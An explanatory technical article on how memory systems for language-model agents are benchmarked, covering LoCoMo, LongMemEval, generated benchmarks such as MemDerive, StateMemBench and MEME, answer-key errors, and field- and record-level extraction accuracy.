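# Benchmarking the memory of language-model agents: updates, aggregation and explicit unknowns

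## What an agent's memory is and how it has been tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps. The model reads the task, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads what they return, and continues until it has an answer or has taken an action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes the usual design as one in which the agent discards whatever it observed once the task is over. This works for a one-off request, but not for a coding assistant that should still know a project's conventions after three weeks, or a support agent that handles one customer's case over many conversations.

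A memory system is software that stores information from an agent's past interactions outside the model and supplies it when a question or task arrives. Researchers test a memory system by giving it a history, which is a dated sequence of messages or records, then asking it questions and comparing its answers with reference answers. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask, because a system that reliably finds last month's conversation about a holiday may still return a departure date that has since changed, or add up the costs wrongly.

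### Why the store sits outside the model

A language model can hold information in its weights, the numbers set by training, or in its context window, the text it can read at once. Neither works well as an agent's memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) notes that current production systems cannot reliably update weights one record at a time while the agent is running. The context window's contents are lost when the session ends, and its size has a hard limit. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) puts the windows of that year's models at roughly 100,000 to over a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

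A model can fail to use text even when it fits in the context window. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the conversations that held the evidence for each question, but 60.6% when given a whole history of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of that drop is dated, but context windows are still limited.

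A memory system also differs from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a fixed collection and adds them to the model's prompt. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, use the term "agent memory system" only for software that also writes, revises and removes stored information.

### The write path and the read path

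The write path is the steps that turn incoming text into stored memory. The read path is the steps that use a question to retrieve stored memory and then produce an answer. Wu and colleagues divide the work into indexing, which belongs to the write path, and retrieval and reading, which belong to the read path. The answer model is the model that writes the final answer.

In an example from Petrov and colleagues, a user mentions that the team tried the Postgres database for its session store, found it too slow and switched to Redis. One system saves the sentence verbatim. When asked later which database the session store uses, it has to find and interpret the sentence, and may wrongly answer Postgres. Another system interprets the sentence on arrival and writes two records, Redis with the status "active" and Postgres with the status "rejected", so it can answer the later question with a lookup.

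The second approach moves the risk of misinterpreting a sentence from the read path to the write path, where one mistake affects every later answer that uses the record instead of a single answer. Condensing the history can also lose information. Let X be the original history, Z the stored version and A the answer to some future question. If the system computes Z from X alone, then I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, so Z can never give more information about the answer than X does. Since nobody knows the future questions at writing time, any detail left out may turn out to matter.

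But the inequality does not measure how easily a model can use the information that remains. Wu and colleagues found that replacing conversations with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that draw on several conversations. They suspect the facts were easier to find and read together because their format was uniform.

### Kinds of memory system

The simplest design keeps the whole history in the context window, with no separate store, and drops the oldest text when the window is full.

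Raw retrieval keeps the history as text, cuts it into passages and fetches only a few of them. It can do so by keywords. BM25, the standard formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Or it can use embeddings: a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same to the question and ranks passages by cosine similarity,

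cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q and p are the lists for question and passage. The value is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. With either method the answer model receives the k best-ranked passages, often five or ten, hence the name top-k retrieval.

Other systems rework the text before storing it, and Zhou and colleagues describe the main variants. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short, self-contained facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, and searches them by embedding. Zep builds a graph that links people and things by relations such as "works at", and the read path can follow these links. When a relation no longer holds, Zep marks it as invalid but keeps it. In Letta, the model itself decides when to search the store, by calling a function.

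An agent can also keep notes in files that it opens and edits. Petrov and colleagues tested two versions of this with Markdown files in an experiment on shared lunch bills, one that kept every transaction and one that kept only the balances. Their own product, xmemory, stores records that follow a schema, which is a fixed list of the kinds of object, field and relation that a memory must store. To save information, xmemory fills in the fields and checks them. To retrieve it, xmemory runs something close to a database query.

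Zhou and colleagues ran twelve memory systems on eleven datasets, and none did best on all of them. How well a system did depended on the kind of question as well as the kind of store.

### Six kinds of question

Petrov and colleagues sort the questions people put to a memory into six kinds. The examples here come from an imaginary kitchen renovation.

| Kind of question | Example | What a correct answer needs |
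|---|---|---|
| Thematic recall | What were we saying about the kitchen floor? | Some passages on the subject |
| Single fact | Which tile did we choose? | The one passage that names the tile |
| Current state | Who is our electrician now? | The latest of several values |
| Relation | Which of the workmen did my sister recommend? | Two or more records, correctly linked |
| Aggregation | How much have we paid so far? | Every payment, each counted once |
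| Negative question | Which rooms have we not measured yet? | The full list of rooms and every measurement |

Similarity search suits the first kind, thematic recall, because it ranks passages by how closely they match the question's subject, which is all the task requires. Retrieving a slightly off-topic passage or missing a relevant one rarely spoils the answer.

For the other kinds, the ranking measures the wrong thing. Suppose the history contains fourteen payments, each in its own passage, and the system retrieves ten passages. At least four payments never reach the answer model, so the total is too low, and the ranked list doesn't show that any are missing. A larger k would help if the system knew how many payments there were. In the electrician example, a message from March naming Mark and a message from June naming his replacement match the question about equally well, because similarity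 doesn't depend on which came later. The unmeasured rooms may not appear in any passage. Petrov and colleagues make the general point that similarity is a matter of degree while a fact is right or wrong, and that precise questions contain operations (equal to, after, except, how many) that a ranking does not carry out. BM25 has the same weakness because it also produces a ranking.

This argument is about guarantees, and the people making it sell the alternative. A good answer model can make up for many shortcomings in retrieval by comparing the dates on the passages it receives and adding up figures. Wu and colleagues used embedding retrieval to search histories of 500 conversations and gave GPT-4o the ten top-ranked exchanges. GPT-4o answered 67.0% of questions correctly, rising to 72.0% when extracted facts were added to the index. Similarity search therefore often retrieves enough to answer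 a precise question, but its results don't show when something needed is missing.

### LoCoMo

Early tests of conversational memory used much shorter histories. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), pairs of paid participants chatted over at most five sessions, resuming the conversation after hours or days. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a dataset intended to go well beyond five sessions.

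Language-model agents drafted the benchmark's conversations. In each one, two agents, each with its own personality and a timeline of causally linked life events, talked over many sessions and could share pictures. Human annotators then edited the conversations to remove contradictions and keep them true to the timelines. The benchmark's three tasks are answering questions, summarising the events in a speaker's life, and continuing a dialogue that contains images.

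Two sets of statistics for LoCoMo are in circulation. The project page for *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* gives an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation, with up to 35 sessions. The published paper gives 600 turns, 16,000 tokens and up to 32 sessions. Maharana explained the difference on GitHub, in reply to praeclarumjj3's *Evaluation Benchmark Details* (2024): the team first released 50 conversations and later kept only the longest, for which it published the questions. The ten remaining conversations average 27.2 sessions each, according to *AMA* (2026), and have 1,986 questions in total, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026).

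The questions fall into five types. Single-hop questions need one piece of evidence and multi-hop questions need several. Temporal questions concern dates and order, open-domain questions also require common sense or world knowledge, and adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation. Most users omit the adversarial questions and keep the other 1,540: 841 single-hop, 282 multi-hop, 321 temporal and 96 open-domain. This removes 446 questions, more than a fifth of the set, and LoCoMo's only direct check on whether a system reports that an answer is missing. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two reasons for the omission: most of the systems it compares do not support such questions, and detecting an unanswerable question is a different skill from the one under study. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026),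 from October, still omits them.

Maharana and colleagues graded answers by F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is easy to compute and repeatable, but it is crude, because a wrong answer can score as high as a correct one. If the reference is "7 May 2023", the correct reply "She went on 7 May 2023" (P = 1/2, R = 1) and the wrong reply "8 May 2023" (P = R = 2/3) both have an F1 of 2/3.

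Later users therefore turned to an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers against the reference. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the judge receives the system's answer and the correct one and returns 1 or 0. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports the mean and spread of three judge runs, and also gives F1 for LoCoMo. Unlike F1, a judge can recognise a paraphrase, but Ding and colleagues note that the known biases of judges include a preference for longer answers and for text from the judge's own model. They add that some checks need no judge, such as whether a deleted value still turns up.

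No grading method can rescue a bad reference answer, and Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) counts 99 errors among the 1,540.

### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues instead built LongMemEval around conversations between a user and an assistant. They objected that LoCoMo and the benchmarks before it never tested whether a system could recall what the assistant had said or reason with information the user had since updated.

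The benchmark has 500 questions, each with its own history. A language model first wrote background stories about users, covering 164 attributes such as belongings and life events, and proposed questions based on them. Human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions, then broke each answer down into the statements that support it. A model acting as the user worked each statement into a conversation about something else. For instance, the user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that they bought a new car. After people edited these conversations, software scattered them among unrelated ones and gave every conversation a date. A history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens in the smaller setting, LongMemEval-S, and 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens in the larger one, LongMemEval-M.

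There are seven types of question. Three concern a single session: something the user said, something the assistant said, or a preference the reply should respect. Multi-session questions require comparing or adding up information from two or more sessions. Temporal questions involve dates. The remaining two types matter most for later work. Knowledge-update questions concern a fact that changed, and the system must give the current value. For abstention, the team rewrote 30 questions to rest on a false premise, such as asking the name of a dog the user never mentioned owning, and the system should answer that it does not know.

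GPT-4o judged the answers, using separate instructions for each type of question, and agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Annotators marked where the evidence lies, so the benchmark can score retrieval separately, by the share of the evidence that appears in the top k results.

In August 2024 the team tested two commercial assistants by hand on 97 of the questions, with histories of only three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when given the full chat history. ChatGPT, running on the same model but relying on its memory feature, answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned indirectly. Both faults occurred in writing to memory, so better search would not have fixed them.

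LongMemEval-S gives each question its own history, so a memory system must process about 57 million tokens in a full run. Hu and colleagues repacked part of it into five long dialogues with 300 questions, which lets a system build each memory once and answer many questions from it.

### What later tests went after

Neither benchmark sorts its questions by the six kinds in the table. LongMemEval's multi-session type includes both counting and comparing, and LoCoMo's multi-hop type is defined by how many pieces of evidence an answer needs rather than what a system must do with them. Petrov and colleagues also complain that many questions test reasoning more than memory. One LoCoMo question asks about a speaker's financial status. The reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence is his remark that his children have so much while others do not, so a system could store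 the remark perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

Newer tests extend the two. Hu and colleagues added long lists of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, to test whether a system uses the newer version. *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026) adapts LoCoMo's question types, adds knowledge updates and mixes conversations with long documents. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) lengthens the conversations, from 128,000 tokens to more than a million. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether a reply stays consistent with constraints from earlier in the conversation, instead of testing recall of stated facts. Petrov and colleagues wrote narrower questions that need little or no reasoning, have one unambiguous answer and make it clear whether a fact was lost in extraction, writing or reading.

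## Building a test history whose correct answers can be computed

An annotator can check the answer to a single-fact question against one passage. A total, such as the amount paid so far, is much harder to check because the annotator must find every payment, and the total doesn't show whether one is missing. If an annotator notices each relevant record 99% of the time and misses are independent, the chance of noticing all of 44 relevant records is 0.99⁴⁴, or about 64%.

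Confirming that something did not happen is even harder. An annotator can confirm a payment from one message, but has to read the whole history to confirm that there were no others, because usually no single message rules them out. Answers can also become outdated as the history grows, so if a benchmark asks the same question at five points, somebody has to work out five answers.

Audits of hand-checked answer keys keep finding mistakes. The errors Penfield Labs counted in LoCoMo include reference answers with invented facts and wrong reasoning about time. *LazyMem* (2026) reports wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, about 6%, which is close to Penfield Labs' rate. *MemTrace* (2026) also reports annotation errors in all three of its datasets, despite careful human verification.

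Reviewers of *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a test on long documents, found counts and lists the hardest answers to verify. They audited lookups and comparisons from end to end, but not counts and lists. For about 95 count and list questions, a capable system's answers differed from the answer key, but the reviewers left the key unchanged because they could not prove it wrong.

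### Events before text

In *MemDerive*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) first write the history in symbols, then have a program compute every answer, and finally turn the symbols into natural language. This reverses the usual order, so nobody has to find the answers by reading the text.

Each event in the history is a triple (t, r, A), where t is the time the event becomes known, r is a record in natural language, and A is a set of actions that each assert a fact or declare a rule. The memory system receives only the records, while the program that computes the answers works only from the actions. That program uses Datalog, a language in which one lists facts and if-then rules, and the computer applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Gao and colleagues extend Datalog with negation and aggregation, such as counting.

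Every question also has a cutoff τ. The program ignores events later than τ, so it can compute the correct answer for any date in the history.

### Vera's business trips

Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a small history about an employee, Vera, set in fictional places. The question is how many of her 2026 business trips go outside her home country.

| No. | Month | Record, in short | Fact it asserts |
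|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | The city of Ashfell lies in Corvia | cityIn(Ashfell, Corvia) |
| 2 | January | So does the city of Corby | cityIn(Corby, Corvia) |
| 3 | January | Lunmar belongs to Meleth | cityIn(Lunmar, Meleth) |
| 4 | January | Halewick belongs to Drossel | cityIn(Halewick, Drossel) |
| 5 | January | Personnel file: Vera works from Ashfell | basedIn(Vera, Ashfell) |
| 6 | February | Hotel booking in Lunmar for Trip-Anser | dest(Anser, Lunmar) |
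| 7 | March | Hotel booking in Halewick for Trip-Grus | dest(Grus, Halewick) |
| 8 | April | Hotel booking in Halewick for Trip-Ibex | dest(Ibex, Halewick) |
| 9 | June | Vera's trips for 2026 are Anser, Grus and Ibex, with no others | trip(Vera, T) for each of the three, and complete(trip) |
| 10 | July | Trip-Grus: Halewick cancelled, hotel in Corby instead | dest(Grus, Corby) |
| 11 | August | Chat remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk | none |

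Three rules connect these facts to the question. In them, P stands for a person, T for a trip, C for a city, and N and M for countries.

- country(T, N) holds if dest(T, C) and cityIn(C, N) hold. In words, a trip's country is the country of the city where the traveller currently has a booking.
- home(P, N) holds if basedIn(P, C) and cityIn(C, N) hold. A person's home country is the country of the city they work from.
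- outside(P, T) holds if trip(P, T), country(T, N) and home(P, M) hold and N ≠ M. A trip counts as foreign if its country differs from the traveller's home country.

At the end of June, Trip-Anser goes to Lunmar, in Meleth. Trip-Grus and Trip-Ibex go to Halewick, in Drossel. Vera works from Ashfell, so her home country is Corvia. All three trips therefore count as outside Corvia, and the answer is three.

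In July, record 10 moves Trip-Grus to Corby. Corby is in Corvia, so the condition N ≠ M no longer holds for that trip. Only Trip-Anser and Trip-Ibex still count, so the answer at an August cutoff is two. Record 10 is about a hotel and mentions neither a country nor the number of foreign trips, yet it changes the count. This is an implicit change, meaning that a record alters a fact it doesn't mention.

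Record 9 also matters because it contains a completeness statement, a declaration that a list has no members beyond those given. Before Record 9 arrives, the correct answer is "unknown", even though three foreign bookings are already visible.

### Versions, support and the derivation graph

Records 7 and 10 contain two versions of one fact, the destination of Trip-Grus. The current version is the latest one visible at the cutoff, so the current value is Halewick in June and Corby in August, when Halewick is a superseded value. Rules also have versions, since an event can replace an old spending rule with a new one.

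A derived state is a fact that appears in no record but follows from several records by rules. Let B be the current facts and rules at the cutoff, and let C be everything the program can derive from B. The derived states are the members of C that are not in B. Vera's home country and the number of her foreign trips are both derived states.

The support of an answer is all the records that contribute to it. The August answer is supported by nine of the eleven records, 1 to 6 and 8 to 10. Record 7 is excluded because it is out of date, and record 11 because it contains no assertion. A minimal supporting set, which Gao and colleagues call a witness, is a set of records that is enough to derive the answer, but only if none of them is removed. Without record 2, for example, the program could not determine whether Corby is abroad.

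In this example the support and the minimal supporting set are the same nine records, because each fact has only one source. If a twelfth record repeated that Vera works from Ashfell, the support would have ten records, and there would be two minimal supporting sets of nine, one with record 5 and one with the new record. The distinction matters when a benchmark grades the records a system cites, because a system that relies on either source is right.

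The derivation graph shows how the answer follows from the records. Its root is the answer, its inner nodes are the facts, rules and derived states behind it, and its leaves are events. Each edge runs from a node to an input it needs. In simplified form, the August graph looks like this:

```
Number of foreign trips: 2
└─ Foreign trips: Anser, Ibex
   ├─ Vera's home country: Corvia       records 5 and 1
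   ├─ Country of Trip-Anser: Meleth     records 6 and 3
   ├─ Country of Trip-Grus: Corvia      records 10 and 2
   ├─ Country of Trip-Ibex: Drossel     records 8 and 4
   └─ All trips: Anser, Grus, Ibex      record 9
```

Several nodes can use the same input, so the structure is a graph rather than a tree. At the end of June, for example, record 4 helps determine the country of both Trip-Grus and Trip-Ibex. The program builds the graph while it computes the answer, so every correct intermediate value is also known.

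The full benchmark contains a longer version of Vera's question, with a minimal supporting set of 44 records. Few questions have a set that large. The median size is three records and the maximum is 69. Of the 1,503 questions, 1,176 have an ordinary answer, 137 have an answer of zero or an empty list, and 190 have the answer "unknown".

Gao and colleagues also control what makes a question hard. Their generator scatters the supporting records through the history, revises a fact several times, places superseded records late, and varies how many operations a question combines. In 47% of the questions, deriving the correct answer requires excluding a superseded version.

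### Two other generators

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also computes the answers for its benchmark, StateMemBench, before producing any text. *MEME* (2026) does the same and concentrates on facts that depend on other facts.

| | MemDerive | StateMemBench | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic form | Dated events and Datalog rules | A sequence of typed operations | A graph of dependencies with conditional rules |
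| Subjects | Travel claims, shopping, degree planning | Research, shopping, personal finance | Personal life, software projects |
| Histories | 10, with 4,692 events in all | 234 conversations | 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens |
| Questions | 1,503 | 322 | 684 |

A StateMemBench conversation begins as a small program. Its operations declare a rule, update a value, make a limited exception, commit to a decision or retract something. An evaluator replays them in order and computes the correct answer.

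Fan and colleagues then run several deliberately simplistic reading policies on the same operations, each a short program that imitates one way a memory system can fail. For instance, a policy may use the most recent mention, use the most frequent value, repeat an old total without recalculating it, or drop an earlier decision too readily. A scenario is a trap if at least one policy's answer differs from the full replay's, and the policies that differ determine what kind of mistake it tests.

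In one shopping scenario, the user orders 10 snack packs a week and says that two weeks therefore require 20. Later, the user cuts the weekly amount to 7. When the user asks how many packs to order for a two-week trip, the evaluator computes 2 × 7 = 14, while the policy that repeats stated totals returns 20. In a research scenario, a team agrees to put the model with the best F1 score in its main table. The team repeatedly mentions a BERT classifier, which scores 0.448, but notes only once that the logistic regression model's score has risen to 0.695. A reader who chooses the model mentioned most often would wrongly pick BERT.

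StateMemBench also includes "anti-traps", in which the earlier answer remains correct. These prevent a system from scoring well by always preferring the latest information. For every question, the generator prepares three or four possible answers, including the correct one and the one a lazy policy would give. The system under test doesn't see these answers, but the grader uses them to distinguish replies based on an outdated or misleading value from replies that are wrong in some other way.

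*MEME* instead starts from two handmade graphs, one with 39 entities and 34 dependencies for personal life, and one with 51 entities and 27 dependencies for software projects. An entity is an item such as "medication" or "deploy command". For each episode, the generator picks an entity to change, follows the graph to find the entities that depend on it, and assigns consistent initial values. For instance, if the user has no vehicle, the commute can't involve driving.

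Let p be an entity whose value changes to p*, and let v depend on p. The correct new value of v is

v* = φ(p*) if the conversation gives a replacement rule φ for v, and "uncertain" if it gives none.

The benchmark calls the first sort of question Cascade and the second Absence. In one Cascade episode, the user's tendinitis clears up. The user had said earlier that if their health condition changed they would switch to yoga twice a week, and that if their exercise routine changed they would work out at Crysthene Pool. The program applies the two rules in turn to compute the new place to exercise, which is two steps from the news about the tendinitis. In an Absence question, the user might say that their commute depends on where they live and then move house, without giving a rule for what the new commute will be.

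Both benchmarks state the dependencies explicitly in the conversation. Fan and colleagues do this so that a failure reflects how a system maintains its information rather than a failure to guess that two facts are related. But no record in Vera's history states that a trip's country is the country of its destination, so the answer model has to supply that rule from common sense.

### Keeping pretrained knowledge out

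If Trip-Anser had gone to Lyon, a language model could place it in France without record 3, and the question would partly test geography. Gao and colleagues therefore invent every person, place, organisation, product, course and currency that a model might otherwise recognise. *MEME* also uses invented names, such as Veltrion for a software framework. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, cites a test from another benchmark, MemGym, on which leading models scored 70–85% from pretrained knowledge when the names were real.

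StateMemBench keeps some real names, as the BERT example shows. Its surface details come from research papers and from shopping and card-transaction data, but the generator independently samples the values that matter, so knowing the source material doesn't help.

Running a model without the history is a simple check on either approach. Fan and colleagues tried this with two models on StateMemBench, and neither answered more than 0.6% of questions correctly. Spencer's control without memory scored 15.2%, probably largely because the history doesn't contain the answers to some of his questions, and the correct response to those is "I don't know".

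Invented names can become less useful once a benchmark is public, because later models may train on it. Gao and colleagues can then generate new scenarios of the same design. Doing this with hand-annotated conversations would be slow and expensive.

### Distractors and filler

A distractor, such as record 11, is a record outside the support that resembles relevant information. The full version of Vera's question is about trips "abroad", and only distractors contain that word. The supporting records mention hotels and cities, so a keyword search finds the chat remark more easily than the bookings.

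Filler is unrelated conversation that makes the history longer. It has to stay unrelated because it could otherwise change the correct answer. *MEME* takes its filler from LongMemEval and a public collection of coding chats. For each fact the generator might use, software retrieves the ten most similar filler conversations, and a language model checks them for conflicts. This check removed 121 of 1,130 conversations in the personal domain and 127 of 9,135 in the software domain.

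Some conflicts were subtle. One conversation mentioned the user's family home, but one of the benchmark's possible facts was that the user lives in a one-bedroom apartment. Another listed a reviewer named Chris Chen, whom a reader could confuse with the team lead, Sarah Chen. A final keyword filter removes filler that conflicts with the episode's facts.

### Checking that the facts survive

The program guarantees that an answer follows from the symbols, but the memory system receives only the text, which may omit something the answer depends on. If the sentence about Corby dropped the name of the trip, the computed answer of two would still be correct, but no reader could work it out from the text.

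MemDerive requires each record to include every detail of its fact. When Gao and colleagues gave the answer model only the supporting records, it answered 96% of the questions correctly, so details missing from the records can't affect many questions.

The other benchmarks have language models write whole conversations, which read more naturally but can go wrong in more ways. For StateMemBench, software checks that every essential fact appears in its assigned session and that no forbidden phrase appears. The model rewrites any scenario that fails. *MEME* inserts its dependency rules and exact-recall facts word for word from templates, and has two copies of a language model bring up the remaining facts in conversation. One model then marks the message that conveys each fact, and a model from a different company checks the meaning. It also checks the wording of conditional statements, because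 "I will take the subway if I move" must not turn into "I take the subway".

Fan and colleagues also test each question with two models. To check that the question is fair, they require a strong model that receives only the relevant sessions to answer correctly in at least two thirds of its attempts. To select for difficulty, they require a weaker model that receives the full conversation to fall into the trap in at least three of five attempts, except in anti-traps, where it must answer correctly. Failure rates on StateMemBench therefore measure how well systems resist chosen traps, not how often they err in everyday use.

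Spencer's generator scripts the life of a fictional user, with start and end dates for each fact, and has a language model write the chats and emails. Software confirms that each planted fact is present. A model then reads the complete text and tries to answer every question. It answered 215 of 220. For the other five, the only evidence came from a third party, such as a relative's email, and the model did not treat it as established. That seems reasonable, because a script can count something as true that a careful reader of the text would still doubt. Spencer removed the five questions.

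### When a computed answer is wrong

The answer key in the first data release of *MEME* was wrong for ten Absence questions. It listed "uncertain", but the conversations contained the replacement value, which was the correct answer. The figure of 684 questions excludes these ten, although earlier versions of the paper included them in their results.

Ten out of 694 is about 1.4%, well below the rate that the audits found in LoCoMo. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the ten are only the known errors. All ten are in one task, so the error rate there is higher.

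Mistakes in generated data tend to come in groups, because a faulty rule or template can spoil every question that uses it. A human annotator who misreads one conversation spoils only one answer. Mistakes in generated data are easier to repair, though, since correcting the rule and rerunning the program corrects all the affected answers.

Most of the checks above look for missing facts and are worse at finding facts that shouldn't be there. If a language model writing Vera's conversations had her mention a fourth trip, all the planted facts would still be present, but the computed count could be wrong. Spencer found one case of invented content in his data through the test in which a model reads everything, but he notes that a model can answer correctly despite such additions. He leaves a systematic search for unsupported facts to future work.

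## Testing whether facts are written down correctly

The list of facts used to generate a history shows the correct answers and what a memory system should have stored after each record. A tester can therefore check whether the system stores facts correctly before asking any questions.

### What can go wrong in a record

Petrov and colleagues split writing into three decisions: whether the text mentions an object of a given kind, which of that object's fields it mentions, and what their values are. A field the text doesn't mention must stay empty.

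In an imaginary insurance claim, Ana Ruiz phones on 3 May to report that a burst pipe has flooded her brother Luis's kitchen. Luis's policy covers his house, built in 1987, and a garage. Nobody says when the garage was built. A memory system could record these facts incorrectly in at least five ways.

| Error | What the stored record contains |
|---|---|
| Omission | The house but not the garage |
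| Wrong value | A house built in 1978 |
| Invented value | An insured car that nobody mentioned |
| Wrong link | Ana as the policyholder |
| Guess in an empty field | 1987 as the year of the garage |

The guess about the garage is hard to notice later because it is plausible and has the right format. Petrov and colleagues try to prevent such guesses by telling the model to leave a date empty if the text doesn't give one, and not to infer or approximate it.

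Some errors cause harm only later. Spencer describes a system that stored a user's permanent allergy in a field meant for their current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system updated that field as designed, replacing the allergy with the cold.

A scorer also needs rules for what counts as a match. Langfuse's *Evaluate and Improve Structured Extraction*, a worked example from a maker of testing software, accepts a date in any common format and an amount within 1%, but requires the exact year because a 1% tolerance on 1987 would allow an error of about 20 years. If the reference leaves an optional field empty, any extracted value counts as wrong. If it leaves a required field empty, the scorer treats the reference as incomplete and skips the field.

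### From fields to whole outputs

Field-level accuracy is the share of values that are correct. Testers often report it as F1, computed over extracted values instead of words. Object-level accuracy is the share of objects with every field correct, and output-level accuracy is the share of documents with every object correct.

Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, give an example with two documents of three fields each. If a model gets one field wrong, its field accuracy is 5/6, but its output accuracy is 1/2.

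The gap widens as records grow. If a record has m fields, each correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then

P(record correct) = pᵐ.

For 20 fields at 97% each, this gives 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, so barely more than half of the records are fully correct.

That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. At 97% field accuracy, a 20-field record contains 0.6 errors on average. If no record had more than one error, 60% of records would have one and 40% would be fully correct. If the errors instead fell in as few records as possible, making every field in them wrong, 97% of records would be fully correct. The same field accuracy is therefore compatible with any share of fully correct records between 40% and 97%.

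Real errors are not independent. A system that misses the garage omits all of the garage's fields, and one that confuses Ana with Luis may get several fields wrong. A language model also generates each part of a record based on what it has already written, so one wrong value can lead to others. These effects concentrate errors in fewer records. But a field that is difficult in every document, such as an incident type with 15 possible values, can cause errors in many records that are otherwise correct.

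Petrov and colleagues therefore also give a formula that doesn't assume independence:

P(record correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ,

where qᵢ is the probability that field i is correct given that all the fields before it are.

They calculate that allowing two attempts at each field would raise the 54% to about 98%, since (1 − 0.03²)²⁰ ≈ 0.98. This assumes that a check catches every wrong value and that the second attempt doesn't tend to repeat the first mistake. Both assumptions are optimistic, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead a model twice and a format check can't detect that 1978 should be 1987.

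### The insurance-claims test

Petrov and colleagues measured all three levels on a cleaned version of an insurance-claims dataset, running each system ten times. Goh and Mueller, of the data-quality company Cleanlab, had published the original dataset after finding wrong or inconsistent reference outputs in every public extraction benchmark they examined. Langfuse found that 11 of 27 insured objects in the original dataset lacked the identifier that the schema requires.

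| System | Field F1 | Objects fully correct | Outputs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.15% | 79.24% | 34.00% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 96.39% | 83.98% | 44.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.40% | 83.56% | 42.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.56% | 83.31% | 42.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 97.17% | 89.24% | 61.67% |
| xmemory | 96.97% | 86.61% | 50.00% |
| xmemory with LLM judge | 97.53% | 90.42% | 62.67% |

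GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ by two points at field level but by almost 28 points on whole outputs. Even the best system made at least one mistake in more than a third of the claims.

The authors sell xmemory, which leads Gemini by only one point. The original dataset has 30 claims, and the reported percentages fit that number. Ten runs would then produce 300 outputs, with 188 correct for xmemory with the judge and 185 for Gemini. The standard deviations between runs, 4.9 and 3.6 points, are both larger than the lead.

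xmemory extracts records in steps, while the other models write each record in a single pass. Without the judge, which checks the extraction and sends back corrections, xmemory scored well below Gemini. The test therefore supports adding a judge more clearly than it supports extracting in steps. It also covers only single documents with a fixed schema, unlike the paper's separate comparison of complete memory systems.

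### Looking inside the store

A memory system can answer questions correctly even if it recorded some facts badly, so testing only its answers can miss these errors. Spencer had a language model audit the stored memories of 11 fictional users and mark each scripted fact as correct, distorted or absent. The audits covered two methods of writing memories, each run three times, for a total of 66 audits. A two-stage writer preserved 84.5% of the facts but used about 4.6 times as many tokens as a single-call extractor, which preserved 74.6%.

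Spencer then matched the facts to questions. Systems answered 24.2% of questions wrongly when the underlying fact was distorted or absent, and 1.6% when it was correct. Distorted or absent facts accounted for 79% of all wrong answers. But systems still correctly answered about three quarters of the questions about such facts, so a tester who looked only at answers would have missed most of the damage.

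Spencer stresses that this is an association. Some facts may be hard both to record correctly and to answer questions about, and the same model judged the stored facts and the answers. He also cites two studies in which the method of writing facts to memory made little difference. In one, it changed accuracy by 3 to 8 points, while the retrieval method changed it by about 20. He attributes these results to the short histories both studies used, such as those in LoCoMo.

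In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) compare inspecting the store to a unit test, which checks one component of a program rather than the whole. Their benchmark, FEB-30, has 147 documents in 30 sequences, and each sequence follows a fact as it evolves. In one sequence, a customer runs a PostgreSQL database, considers two replacements and then chooses one. After each document, the tester compares the store with the claims it should contain by then.

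In 11 runs of a memory system of a common design, the store covered 60.6% of the expected claims on average, while the answers scored 48.8%. The two scores for a single sequence differed by 16.8 points on average. In about a fifth of the sequences, one score was above 50% and the other below.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring. The store's score is an average over all stages of a sequence, but the questions concern only the last stage, when there is most to remember. Toma and colleagues also designed one group of sequences so that a strong model would answer correctly despite a faulty memory. The opposite happened, with the store scoring 82.2% and the answers 54.5%.

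They also learned details from inspecting the store that they couldn't have learned from the answers. The system chose the right operation, such as creating a fact or updating an existing one, only 20.1% of the time. They report that 71.4% of expected claims were missing from the store. That figure must be counted differently from the 60.6% coverage, because otherwise the two would add up to 100%.

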